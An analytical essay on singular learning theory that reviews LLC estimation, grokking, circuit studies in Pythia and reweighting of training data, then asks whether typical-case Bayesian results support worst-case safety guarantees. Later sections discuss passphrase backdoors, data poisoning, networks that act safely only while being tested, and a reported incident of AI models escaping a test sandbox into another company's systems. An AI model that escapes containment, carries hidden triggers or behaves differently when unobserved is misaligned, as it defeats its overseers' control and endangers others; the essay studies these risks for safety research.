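Ordinary polynomials are regular models, so λ should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, and more so when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Restricting the inputs can't create singularities, contrary to Lakkapragada's suggestion, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. A more likely reason is that when inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, *x*¹⁰⁰ is never larger than about 10⁻³⁰, so its coefficient can take almost any value without affecting the loss. There were also only 500 data points for degrees of up to about 1,000. If this is the explanation, the experiment illustrates Vaintrob's point, since the estimate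 reflects the scale of the measurement and not the limit in the theorem.

Other tests concern when a network will move from one solution to another. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but begins to do well on new ones only much later. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. The experiment tested the hypothesis, borrowed from the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions, that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The trend counted as consistent with the hypothesis, but the fit was weak. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, even the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions.

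Neither result is much evidence for or against SLT, because the test used the wrong quantity. Reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier, but the experiment compared only the free energies before and after the transition. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) addresses the corresponding mathematics.

Cullen and colleagues tracked the LLC during grokking on the same 53-hour task, in networks with 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC rose and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, even though they estimated it from training data alone. The average curvature of the loss followed a similar pattern during the transition. Afterwards the curvature rose while the LLC kept falling, so the two measure different things.

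Their formulas fit this picture less well. For a generalising network with *K* hidden units and a *p*-hour clock, they derive λ = *K*(3*p* − 1)/2, which is 80,896 here. A regular model with the same number of weights would have λ = 81,408. The formula therefore discounts only one direction per hidden unit, the one along which rescaling the unit leaves the network's output unchanged. For a memorising network, their upper bound is *pK*/2, or 27,136, which is lower than the generalising value even though the measured LLC fell during grokking. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula applies to a network with a frozen hidden layer, and Cullen and colleagues warn that λ for trained networks may be lower than the generalising formula gives. The formulas therefore don't yet explain the measured fall.

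The experiments confirmed that the final LLC grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. But the mean-field account also predicts that each unit adds a fixed amount, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations, though the size of that amount might.

### Theorem, approximation or analogy

Grokking happens on a fixed dataset, so the λ log *n* term can't by itself cause it. It is therefore an analogy to say that a network moves through solutions during training as a Bayesian learner does when it gets more data. Experiments such as the one with the cheese can support this analogy, but Watanabe's proofs don't cover it.

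| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The free energy and error formulas hold for a fixed model with unlimited data | Theorem about Bayesian learners, under Watanabe's conditions |
| Gradient descent with suitable added noise samples a posterior | Mathematical result for tiny steps and very long runs |
| LLC estimates recover λ | Approximation: good for exact low-rank matrices, too low for high-degree polynomials |
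| The free energy formula works at realistic sample sizes | Approximation: good in a toy model of superposition, poor in Vaintrob's two examples |
| Ordinary training finds solutions in proportion to their posterior probability | Approximation: close on one toy task after a fitted correction |
| More training acts like more data | Analogy, with some experimental support |
| Free energy differences set the time to grok | Analogy, with weak and mixed results |

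## What has been measured in trained networks, and what kind of evidence is it?

Researchers have estimated the LLC of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and have used related measurements to choose training data for a 9-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the results are averages over fairly ordinary data. Some confirm predictions the researchers made in advance, while others describe patterns they noticed afterwards. No experiment described here tested for a rare failure or for a network that was concealing something.

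### How to estimate the LLC

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a large network exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start at the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of data, pulls them back a little towards the starting point, and adds random noise. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If the steps are small and numerous enough, it visits each parameter setting *w* with a probability proportional to

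exp(−nβ × loss(w) − ½γ × distance²)

The distance is between *w* and the trained weights, and γ sets the strength of the pull. The number *nβ* is the inverse temperature of the sampling, and raising it makes the sampler favour low-loss settings more strongly. The LLC estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss of the trained network)

To see why this works, take a single direction in which the loss rises by ½μ*u*² at a distance *u*. Without the pull, the sampled settings have an average loss 1/(2*nβ*) above the minimum. Multiplying by *nβ* gives 1/2, however steep the direction is, which is what such a direction adds to λ. With the pull, its contribution becomes

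½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

If *nβ* is 1,000 and γ is 100, a direction with μ = 10 contributes 0.495, one with μ = 0.1 contributes 0.25, and one with μ = 0.001 contributes 0.005. So the estimate is a soft count of the constrained directions, and the choice of *nβ* and γ determines which directions contribute substantially.

A high *nβ* keeps the samples close to the trained network and reduces the bias. Cullen and colleagues note that the bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(*nβ*), so raising *nβ* from a thousand to a million halves it. A high *nβ* also makes the samples move less, which makes the estimate noisier. The sampler can move into the region of a different solution if *nβ* is too low or the pull toward the trained network is too weak. Too strong a pull hides constrained directions.

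The step size and the number of steps matter too, because the sampler takes time to settle. In one set of runs in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), estimates were typically 1.9 times as high when averaged over only the last 60 draws instead of all of them, though the ranking of the network's components hardly changed. Estimates can be negative if the trained network isn't at a minimum of the loss, because the sampler may then find nearby settings with lower loss. Elliott and colleagues therefore interpret the estimate as an approximation to the true LLC only near a local minimum.

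*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that SGLD converges in this use, and that it is hard to tell whether it has converged when the true value is unknown. The checks on deep linear networks, where the true values are known, give some reason to trust the method, but large transformers can't be checked this way. It is therefore safer to compare estimates made with the same settings than to rely on their absolute values.

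### Stages and attention heads in small transformers

The early results came from small transformers. Hoogland and colleagues trained one with 3 million parameters on a large collection of text. Wang and Murfet describe it as two layers of eight attention heads with nothing else between them. Rises and falls in the model's LLC during training marked off stages of learning, and researchers have reported similar stages in other small transformers.

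A follow-up introduced the refined LLC, which measures one component at a time, such as an attention head. The sampler moves only that component's weights, and all the others stay fixed. According to Ji and colleagues, this separated the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms were already known. The refined values don't have to add up to the LLC of the whole network. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², each parameter has a refined LLC of 1/2, but the LLC of the pair is also 1/2, because the loss depends only on their sum.

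These are mostly findings after the fact. Researchers drew the curves from saved checkpoints and matched them to structures that other methods could detect, without a prediction from the theory of when each stage would begin. The estimates average the loss over text like the training data. A structure such as the induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases, affects much of that text, so it is relatively easy to detect in an average.

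### Checking the estimates against compression

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) looked for an independent check on LLC estimates in large models. They tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints available from throughout training. A network with a low LLC should tolerate less precise weights, because more of the nearby settings work equally well. The researchers rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats.

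As expected, checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more values. The relationship was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints, with an *R*² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect line).

This is useful evidence that the estimates capture something real about large models, but it is weaker than the figure suggests. The direction of the relationship was predicted, but the fitted lines leave out some of the checkpoints. Both quantities also rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate, even if they have little to do with each other.

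Nor does the experiment test the formula behind the prediction very precisely. For a network with *d* weights and a small loss tolerance ε, the formula gives the number of bits needed per weight as about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

Since λ is normally at most *d*/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, but distinguishing even two values takes a whole bit. The formula leaves out constants that matter at this tolerance, so the data support the trend more than the equation. Urdshals and colleagues list the likely gap between estimated and true LLCs as a main limitation. They measured average loss on text, which could stay nearly the same even if rounding the weights removed or exposed a rare behaviour.

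### Comparing the geometry with a known circuit

To tell whether a component's geometry reflects what the component does, researchers need a mechanism identified without using the geometry; a compression test isn't enough. Ji and colleagues provided such a mechanism in November 2026 by studying how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets such as ( [ ] ). They measured all 144 of the model's components, 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the blocks that process each position in the text separately), at all 154 released checkpoints.

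Pythia-1B is only moderately good at this task. By the end of training, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four types of closing bracket, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components by switching components off and restoring them. Early components detect the brackets and track which are still open, later ones look up the bracket that needs closing, and the last ones write the answer. They tested this account on new strings by erasing the part of the network's activity that recorded the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed at around 60% when they erased random parts of the same size.

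They then asked whether a component's geometry changes when its importance changes. They measured importance by setting the component's output to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. Their main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, the total curvature of the loss over all the component's weights. The LLC estimate is proportional to this total when *nβ* is low, because each direction contributes in proportion to its steepness μ. When *nβ* is high, each steep direction contributes 1/2, so the estimate depends on how many steep directions there are.

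For each component, they compared the changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next, adjusting for the model's overall loss, the scale of its weights and the training step. The median rank correlation after adjustment was 0.51, where 1 means that the two sets of changes came in exactly the same order and 0 means that they were unrelated. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, and a fresh set of bracket strings gave similar results.

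Most of this agreement came from a trend shared across the model. Pairing each component's curvature with the typical component's change in importance, instead of its own, still gave a median of 0.50. Pairing it with a randomly chosen component gave 0.26. For 82% of components, curvature matched their own importance better than that of most others, so it does carry some information specific to the component. But a rise in one component's curvature is much stronger evidence about the state of the whole model than about that component.

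The count at high *nβ* was more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.40 with the component's own importance and 0.13 with that of the typical component. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 circuit components, compared with 0.47 for the rest, so someone monitoring the count would have missed much of the circuit's growth. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having a larger effect along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't raise the count.

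The count didn't settle at a definite value either. It grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in the inverse temperature, because there was no clear gap between constrained and free directions. This fits Vaintrob's objection that the exact limits in the theorems may not describe large networks.

### How far the sampler moves

These results didn't come from ordinary SGLD, because it moved the weights much too far. Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the model's behaviour stays nearly the same (for example, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points), then ran SGLD with the standard software library's settings. Even with the smaller of two step sizes, a typical run ended with the weights displaced by about three times their usual size. None of the runs ended inside the region.

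Most of the estimates from these runs were negative because the sampler had, in effect, kept training the model on the bracket strings and found a lower loss. In a broader sweep with weaker settings, the full model's loss on closing brackets instead rose from 1.38 nats to 10.56, close to the 10.83 it would get by guessing evenly among the 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary. We can't learn much from such samples about the immediate neighbourhood of the trained network.

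Strengthening the pull doesn't solve the problem. To keep the weights close enough, γ had to be about 700,000, compared with the library's 100, and at that strength the loss had almost no influence on where the sampler went. So the researchers drew small random changes to the weights directly and kept only those inside the region.

This result doesn't show that all earlier estimates were wrong. Ji and colleagues didn't repeat the runs by Urdshals and colleagues, who used a version of SGLD that adapts its step size to each weight and estimated the loss on general text. But the result means that anyone reporting an LLC for a large model should also report how far the sampler moved and how much the predictions changed.

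### What the LLC adds to curvature

SLT's distinctive contribution is to handle directions in which curvature predicts the loss poorly, such as one where the loss rises as *u*⁴. Such directions made very little difference near the trained weights in Pythia-1B. When Ji and colleagues moved the weights by about 2.5% of their usual size, the average rise in loss matched the prediction from curvature alone to within 0.04%. When they moved the weights by 40%, the gap was about 10%, but many of those changes fell outside the region. At a fairly high inverse temperature, the higher-order terms contributed only 0.03% of the LLC estimate.

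Those terms matter more to a sampler that moves further from its starting point. Their size had a median correlation of 0.50 with the ordinary SGLD estimate, but it mostly followed a trend common to all the components and didn't indicate which ones mattered for the task. Unlike the local measurements, the SGLD estimate did track how well the network represented the distance back to the last unclosed bracket. That correlation was 0.46 over the whole of training but only 0.02 from one checkpoint to the next, so we can't use it to determine when that ability formed.

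The best evidence for something beyond curvature comes from pairs of components. A higher-order measure of how one component alters the network's response to another correlated at about 0.15 with the extra effect of switching both off, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. The effect was small but replicated on three new sets of strings.

Measuring components separately can also miss redundancy, because each component may look unimportant if others can stand in for it. Switching off all eight attention heads in the first layer did far more damage than expected from their separate effects. The heads' summed curvature correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not with their joint effect (0.03).

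Ji and colleagues were unusually careful about prediction. They derived four predictions from the mathematics, chose their settings using six checkpoints, and computed the statistics on the other 148. But they tested a single model on one synthetic task, and averaged over the positions in 128 strings where a closing bracket came next. At the final checkpoint, a local LLC estimate ranked components in roughly the same order as their importance, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Measuring changes to the weights in different units and at a different scale raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56, so the result depends partly on a choice the theory doesn't determine.

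### Susceptibilities

An LLC estimate describes a network for one fixed set of data, while a susceptibility describes how a measured property of the network would change if the data shifted slightly. The property might be the loss on a set of test questions, or how much the loss rises when only one attention head varies.

Researchers don't have to retrain the network to estimate this. They sample parameter settings near the trained ones, much as they do for the LLC, and record two numbers for each setting. One is the property, φ. The other is the loss on a particular training example, ℓ, minus the average loss on all the data, *L*. The susceptibility of φ to that example is

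χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If the sampled settings that do badly on an example also tend to have a high φ, giving that example more weight would make those settings less probable. The average φ would then fall, which matches the negative χ that the formula gives. A single batch of samples gives the susceptibility to every training example.

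In the 3-million-parameter model, researchers calculated the susceptibilities of all 16 attention heads to many pieces of text. The second-strongest pattern in these values linked repeated phrases in the data to the induction circuit. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, about half of the clusters of text with similar susceptibilities matched features that sparse coding had found in a larger Pythia model. Both results are matches, made afterwards, to structures that other methods identify. Estimating susceptibilities also requires the same kind of sampling as estimating the LLC, so it can have the same problems.

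### Choosing data to produce a structure

If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change *dh* in the data produces a change *dμ* = χ *dh* in the measured properties. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet used this equation in reverse. They choose the *dμ* they want and solve for the smallest *dh* that should produce it, a method they call patterning.

In their first experiment, they tried to control the induction circuit. They used susceptibilities to identify the tokens linked to it, then multiplied those tokens' influence on training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models for each multiplier. The circuit almost entirely failed to form at 0 and formed earlier than usual at 2 and 4. Models trained on normal data typically had one induction head and occasionally two, whereas those with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Removing the tokens also affected how the network handled numbers and the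 ends of words.

The direction of these effects was a genuine prediction, but a fairly easy one, since most people would expect a model that never learns from repeated phrases to be bad at continuing them.

In the second, harder experiment, small transformers learned to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of each kind in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing a network on the missing strings shows which method it learned, because a counting network wrongly accepts them.

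Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. A Bayesian learner should then move away from the solution whose LLC rises. Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing parentheses. "Almost equal" strings also have two parentheses too many of one kind, but closing ones tend to run ahead of opening ones. Both methods correctly reject both types. Wang and Murfet added many strings of one type or the other to the data and trained 100 new networks on each version:

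| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This prediction is more impressive than the first, because someone without the theory might well have guessed that nearly nested strings would teach a network about nesting. The LLC estimates also changed as predicted, rising substantially for the nesting solution and hardly at all for the counting one.

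The other half of the prediction was wrong. Adding "almost equal" strings was supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. The training results still moved in the intended direction, but not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet suggest that the data changed too much for a method that assumes very small changes.

This experiment comes closest to testing for a hidden difference, because nothing in the training data separates the two kinds of network. But Wang and Murfet already knew both methods, had networks of each kind to measure and knew which strings would distinguish the two kinds. The experiment also didn't test networks that actively conceal such a difference.

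### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a practical problem with reward models, which score a language model's answers during RLHF. Many of them give higher scores to longer or more heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench tests for this bias with pairs of right and wrong answers. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard split.

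They trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B and estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on the three splits. They then set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Hard, calculated a new weight for every pair to reach it, and trained the model again. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

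| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The 14.2-point gain on Hard is about as large as the best published result from another method, which used a different reward model. The weights tended to favour pairs whose preferred answer was shorter, but Wang and colleagues found that weighting by length alone worked much worse. The same weights reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and to some extent in a Llama model. This suggests the weights reflect something about the data and not just the network that produced them.

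Again, the direction of the change was predicted but not its size. Wang and colleagues tried a range of targets and strengths before choosing these, and they used RM-Bench both to define the target and to score the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing, so neither test is fully independent. The gain was also very uneven, with accuracy on Hard questions rising by 36 points for chat and by 0.3 points for code.

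The worst side effect was on requests in the safety category that a model should answer, where accuracy on the Easy split fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The right response to these is usually a full answer and the wrong one a short refusal, so a model that has learned to penalize length can rank the refusal higher. Wang and colleagues traced the fall to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. A more detailed target, which treated each subject separately, raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

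Style bias is common and easy to see, so success in this case doesn't show that the method would work on a rare or concealed fault. The overall RM-Bench score changed by less than half a point despite the 44-point drop. Wang and colleagues could find the drop because the benchmark already had a separate category for those requests.

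## Can typical-case Bayesian results support a worst-case safety claim?

A typical-case result can't establish a worst-case claim without a further premise, because it allows exceptions and a worst-case claim must hold for them too. The reward model whose overall score hid a drop was a mild example. How much the exceptions matter depends on whether they are inputs, trained networks or data distributions.

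### A failure too rare to affect the evidence

Suppose two models behave identically except on one kind of input, which makes up a billionth of the data. One model handles that input correctly, while the other fails, with a loss 10 nats higher each time because it gives the right answer about 22,000 times less probability. The failing model is slightly simpler, with λ lower by 1. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the lower-order terms in the free energy.

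A million training samples contain the rare input 0.001 times on average, so the failure lowers the failing model's log posterior odds by about 0.01 nats. Its lower λ raises them by log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The posterior odds are therefore about a million to one in favour of the model that fails.

The rare input is absent from 999 datasets in 1,000, and in those the failure adds nothing to the model's loss. If the input appears once, the failing model is still favored by 3.8 nats, or about 45 to 1. Two occurrences would reverse the preference, but only about one dataset in two million has that many.

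Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the general condition. The posterior prefers the simpler solution as long as

n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

Here the two models' losses differ by 10⁻⁸, so the right-hand side is 100 million and the simpler model is preferred until there are about 2.1 billion samples. By then the data contain about two of the rare inputs.

More data does help. Tokens of text aren't independent samples, but if we treat 10 trillion of them as if they were, the failure comes up 10,000 times and adds 100,000 nats to the total loss. A model with the failure would need a λ about 3,300 lower to compensate. But developers have far less data about how a model should behave than they have text, and failures can be much rarer than one in a billion. If a model misbehaves only after a passphrase that never occurs in training, the training data provides no evidence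 against it, however much data there is.

The simpler model can be the safe one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defines "saferous" to mean safe while some condition *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. If *E* holds throughout training, every safe example is also a saferous one, so both fit the data equally well. But a saferous network presumably needs extra machinery to check *E*. If this raises λ by 5, after a million samples the posterior favours the safe network by 69 nats, or about 10³⁰ to 1.

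This is probably SLT's most encouraging result on rare failures, but it depends on a difference whose sign and size the theory doesn't determine. A network that already tracks whether it is being tested might need very little extra machinery to behave differently when it isn't. Levine makes the same point more generally, noting that SLT doesn't establish that the solution with the lowest λ is the intended one rather than a shortcut that mimics it on the training data.

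### What an average bound buys

An average bound is still useful. For each input, the divergence measures, in nats, how far a network's probabilities for the possible answers are from the correct probabilities. It is never negative, and *K* is its average over inputs.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the average divergence is 10⁻⁶ nats. Then at most one input in a million can diverge by 1 nat or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 10⁻⁶. This is Markov's inequality, as in the late-train example. In a billion uses, it allows up to 1,000 such inputs on average, and up to 100 that diverge by 10 nats or more.

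Divergence in nats doesn't measure harm, but it limits the probability of a dangerous answer if the correct answers are never dangerous. A network that gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* then has a divergence of at least −log(1 − *p*), which is at least *p*. The average probability of a dangerous answer is therefore at most one in a million, so we should expect no more than 1,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses. This is a good guarantee if a dangerous answer costs about as much as a refund, but a poor one if a single answer could help someone start an epidemic. It also fails if the training data are sometimes dangerous themselves, as text from the internet is.

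For a single input, the bound is much weaker. On an input that makes up a share *s* of all uses, the divergence can reach 10⁻⁶/*s* nats without violating the bound. If *s* is one in a billion, the limit is 1,000 nats, which is no restriction in practice.

An attacker needs only one bad input and can then reuse it. Suppose one input in a million is bad. Even someone trying ordinary prompts at random would need only about a million attempts, which takes 17 minutes at 1,000 a second, and real attackers search more cleverly than that.

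AI systems can do this kind of searching too. *The Off-Support Barrier* (Yoshinori Watanabe, 2026; not the Watanabe who founded SLT) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models exploited a series of software flaws to get out of a supposedly isolated test environment and into another company's systems. Random actions would almost never produce such a sequence, so we can infer very little from its probability under random behaviour about the risk from a system that is looking for one.

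Other kinds of alignment theory face the same problem. UK AISI notes that some proofs about debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, establish honesty in all but a fraction ε of cases. It asks whether anyone can limit what a system is able to do in the remaining cases. Developers can keep training on the inputs a system receives in use, which reduces the mismatch between training and deployment, but this too gives only an average-case bound, so single errors can still happen.

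### One network from the posterior

Suppose the average of 10⁻⁶ comes from SLT, for example with λ = 1,000 and *n* = 1 billion samples. The λ/*n* formula averages over datasets as well as inputs, so we have to apply Markov's inequality again to say anything about a single dataset. It shows that at most one dataset in ten gives an average divergence of 10⁻⁵ or more. For the rest, the bound on large divergences rises from 1,000 to 10,000 per billion uses.

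The formula also describes only predictions averaged over the whole posterior, whereas a developer releases one network. This hardly matters in a regular model, because the single best-fitting parameter setting has the same leading error term as the Bayesian average. But Murfet and colleagues point out that in singular models the coefficient for a single setting is generally larger than λ. Sumio Watanabe's *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) warns that the best-fitting setting in a singular model often diverges, and can generalise very badly even when it doesn't.

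The Gibbs error is more relevant because it is the average error of networks drawn at random from the posterior. If their average excess loss is 10⁻⁶, at most one in 1,000 of them, weighted by posterior probability, has an excess loss of 10⁻³ or more. This typical-case claim about networks would be useful if training amounted to a random draw. As Shlegeris argued, ordinary training isn't optimized to find harmful networks, so what matters is how common they are.

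But a bad draw is worse than a bad input. If one input in 1,000 causes a failure, the failures are spread over many users and somebody will probably notice. If one network in 1,000 is dangerous and the developer happens to get it, every user gets a copy. The expected harm may be the same in both cases, but after a bad draw the developer may not get a second attempt.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a safety argument of this form without relying on SLT. It starts from the premise that difficult and harmful plans need coordinated action over time, so a predictor with random weights would almost never carry one out. Training then makes some predictors much more probable than others, so the argument depends on whether training happens to favour dangerous predictors over others with similar loss. The paper proves a bound on the probability of getting a dangerous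 predictor, and argues that a key quantity in the bound is likely to be small because training doesn't depend on a prediction's effects. A small probability of a dangerous network, given some premises about training, is about the most a typical-case argument can establish, and it doesn't prove that the network someone actually trained is safe.

No argument from typical-case Bayesian results covers a network that somebody has tampered with. Harmful weights with low posterior probability are unlikely to be drawn at random, but an attacker who fine-tunes a network to obey a secret passphrase chooses them deliberately. Poisoned training data cause a different problem, because the samples are no longer independent draws from the distribution the theorem is about.

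Networks can be atypical without any tampering. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on the nested-parentheses task that Wang and Murfet adopted. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like the training data. On the strings left out of training, most networks either checked the nesting or counted parentheses, but a small group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis.

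This third rule misclassifies half of the incorrect training strings, so these networks can't have been using it on familiar data. Li and colleagues suspect it comes from a circuit left over from early in training, which the networks learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. The rule appeared only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay (a small, steady shrinking of the weights). Someone who had studied only the other networks could have truthfully reported that nearly all of them count or check nesting, but would have been wrong to assume the same of these.

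### When the data change

A shift in the data after training doesn't change the network, but it does change *K*, and λ may change with it. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Sumio Watanabe, 2007) stresses that λ in a singular model depends strongly on the true distribution. The bigger problem is that the λ/*n* formula assumes new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so its guarantee doesn't cover shifted data.

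A formula for flat prices might have two inputs, *extra price = u × floor number + v × flights of stairs to climb*. Suppose buyers pay 8 more per floor for the view and 2 less per flight of stairs. If none of the buildings in the data has a lift, the two inputs are always equal, and the data determine only the sum, *u* + *v* = 6. The near-optimal settings form a strip, so λ = 1/2, and the formula soon predicts these sales almost perfectly.

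Then someone uses the formula in a building with a lift, where nobody climbs any stairs. The right answer for the tenth floor is 80, and the formula gives 10*u*. If the priors for *u* and *v* are independent bell curves centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, the posterior for *u* is centred on 3 with a standard deviation of about 7. The Bayesian prediction is therefore 30, and a million more sales from buildings without lifts would not change it.

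Including the new buildings in the distribution raises λ to 1, because *u* and *v* now matter separately. But neither value of λ measures how wrong the old posterior is about buildings with lifts.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found much the same problem in neural networks in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). They sampled the posterior with unusual accuracy, but the resulting predictions did badly when the inputs shifted, even worse than those of conventionally trained networks. When some inputs are linearly dependent, as floors and flights of stairs are here, the data never narrow down certain combinations of weights.

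Conventional training can avoid this. Suppose an input is always zero during training. The most probable value of its weight is then zero, and a network with that weight will still ignore the input if it later becomes active. Networks drawn from the posterior have random values for that weight, so they respond to the input at random. This complicates efforts to make SLT more relevant by showing that gradient descent closely matches the posterior. A closer match would strengthen the guarantees for familiar data, but could mean worse behaviour on unfamiliar data.

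λ can't tell us whether a free direction is dangerous. In the earlier formula, *extra price = a × b × floor number*, λ is also 1/2 at *a* = 2, *b* = 3, and there is also one free direction. But moving along the curve *ab* = 6 never changes a prediction for any building, whereas moving along *u* + *v* = 6 changes every prediction for a building with a lift. Yoshinori Watanabe separates the two cases by counting the directions that affect predictions on any possible input, then subtracting the number that affect predictions on the training inputs. The result is 0 for the product formula and 1 for the stairs formula. Calculating it requires information about inputs outside the training data, which λ doesn't contain.

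Milder shifts do less damage. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) sets out the standard conditions for covariate shift: the frequencies of inputs change, every new input could also have occurred in training, and the right answer to each input stays the same. If no input also becomes more than *R* times as common, the average divergence grows by at most a factor of *R*. With *R* = 1,000, an average of 10⁻⁶ nats becomes at most 10⁻³. If an attacker always sends the same one-in-a-billion input, *R* is 10⁹ and the bound is again 1,000 nats.

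Another approach bounds the error on new data by the error on the original data plus a measure of how much the two distributions differ. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) attributes this approach to earlier researchers. If 1% of the traffic moves to a new kind of request, an error rate of one in a million can become about one in a hundred. Almost all of the bound then comes from the shift, so reducing the original error further barely lowers it.

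λ itself is surprisingly stable under mild shifts. If the network gets every input exactly right and no input becomes more than *R* times as common or as rare, then *K* changes by at most a factor of *R* at each setting. A constant factor doesn't affect the exponent in the volume law, so λ stays the same. Wang and Murfet nevertheless say that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each solution, and their estimates did change when they added more strings of types already in the training data. If both solutions fit the data exactly, as their theory assumes, what changed was the geometry at the scale of the sampling, rather than the limit that defines λ.

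Their experiment also limits Yoshinori Watanabe's conclusion that changing only the frequencies of the training data is provably ineffective for safety on inputs outside the data. Adding "almost nested" strings made every newly trained network count instead of checking the nesting, so reweighting the data can have a very large effect on which network typically results. It doesn't provide a guarantee, because no reweighting can make the data logically imply safe behaviour on other inputs.

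### The case that structure reaches further than tests

Proponents of SLT could accept all of this and still argue that the work is relevant to the worst case. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the best version of this argument. They argue that tests can't reach the cases that matter and that understanding internal structure might, but they never claim that λ/*n* bounds the harm on every input.

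They start from the point that networks can do equally well on the training data but work differently inside. A test on more data from the same source can't tell such networks apart, however large the test is. Levine's example is an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when somebody moved it, it became clear that the agent had learned to go right instead of to collect the coin.

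The next step in the argument is that a model can learn shortcuts instead of the right behaviour, even if the data specify that behaviour. In their example, a constitution with thousands of pages of specifications would leave plenty of room for shortcuts. Some dangerous patterns may also be simple because they are so useful. Elliott and colleagues suggest that gathering resources helps with so many tasks that a single policy of doing so could be simpler than a separate good policy for each task.

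In their cheese experiment, the LLC estimate averaged 126 over 25 training runs while the agent was heading for the corner and 329 once it was heading for the cheese. If we take these figures at face value, then after 100,000 episodes the posterior would put more weight on the corner-seeking agent unless it earned at least about 0.023 less per episode, where finding the cheese earns at most 1. A designer might easily overlook a gap that small. Elliott and colleagues add that any theoretical guarantees of alignment assume that training gets close enough to a safe optimal policy.

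Typical-case results can refute the claim that every network trained in a certain way is safe, by showing that the typical one isn't. SLT is therefore better suited to showing that a training method is unsafe than to showing that it's safe, as long as training resembles the posterior closely enough for the results to hold.

Assurance requires the last step, that internal structure determines behaviour on untested inputs. We trust a pocket calculator on this basis. Nobody has tried all of the roughly 10¹⁶ pairs of eight-digit numbers, but engineers know that the circuit adds digit by digit and carries correctly, which covers every pair. Similarly, if researchers knew that a network checks nesting and that nothing else in it could interfere, they would know its answer to every string. A claim about a mechanism can therefore be worst-case over inputs even if all the evidence for it comes from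 ordinary inputs.

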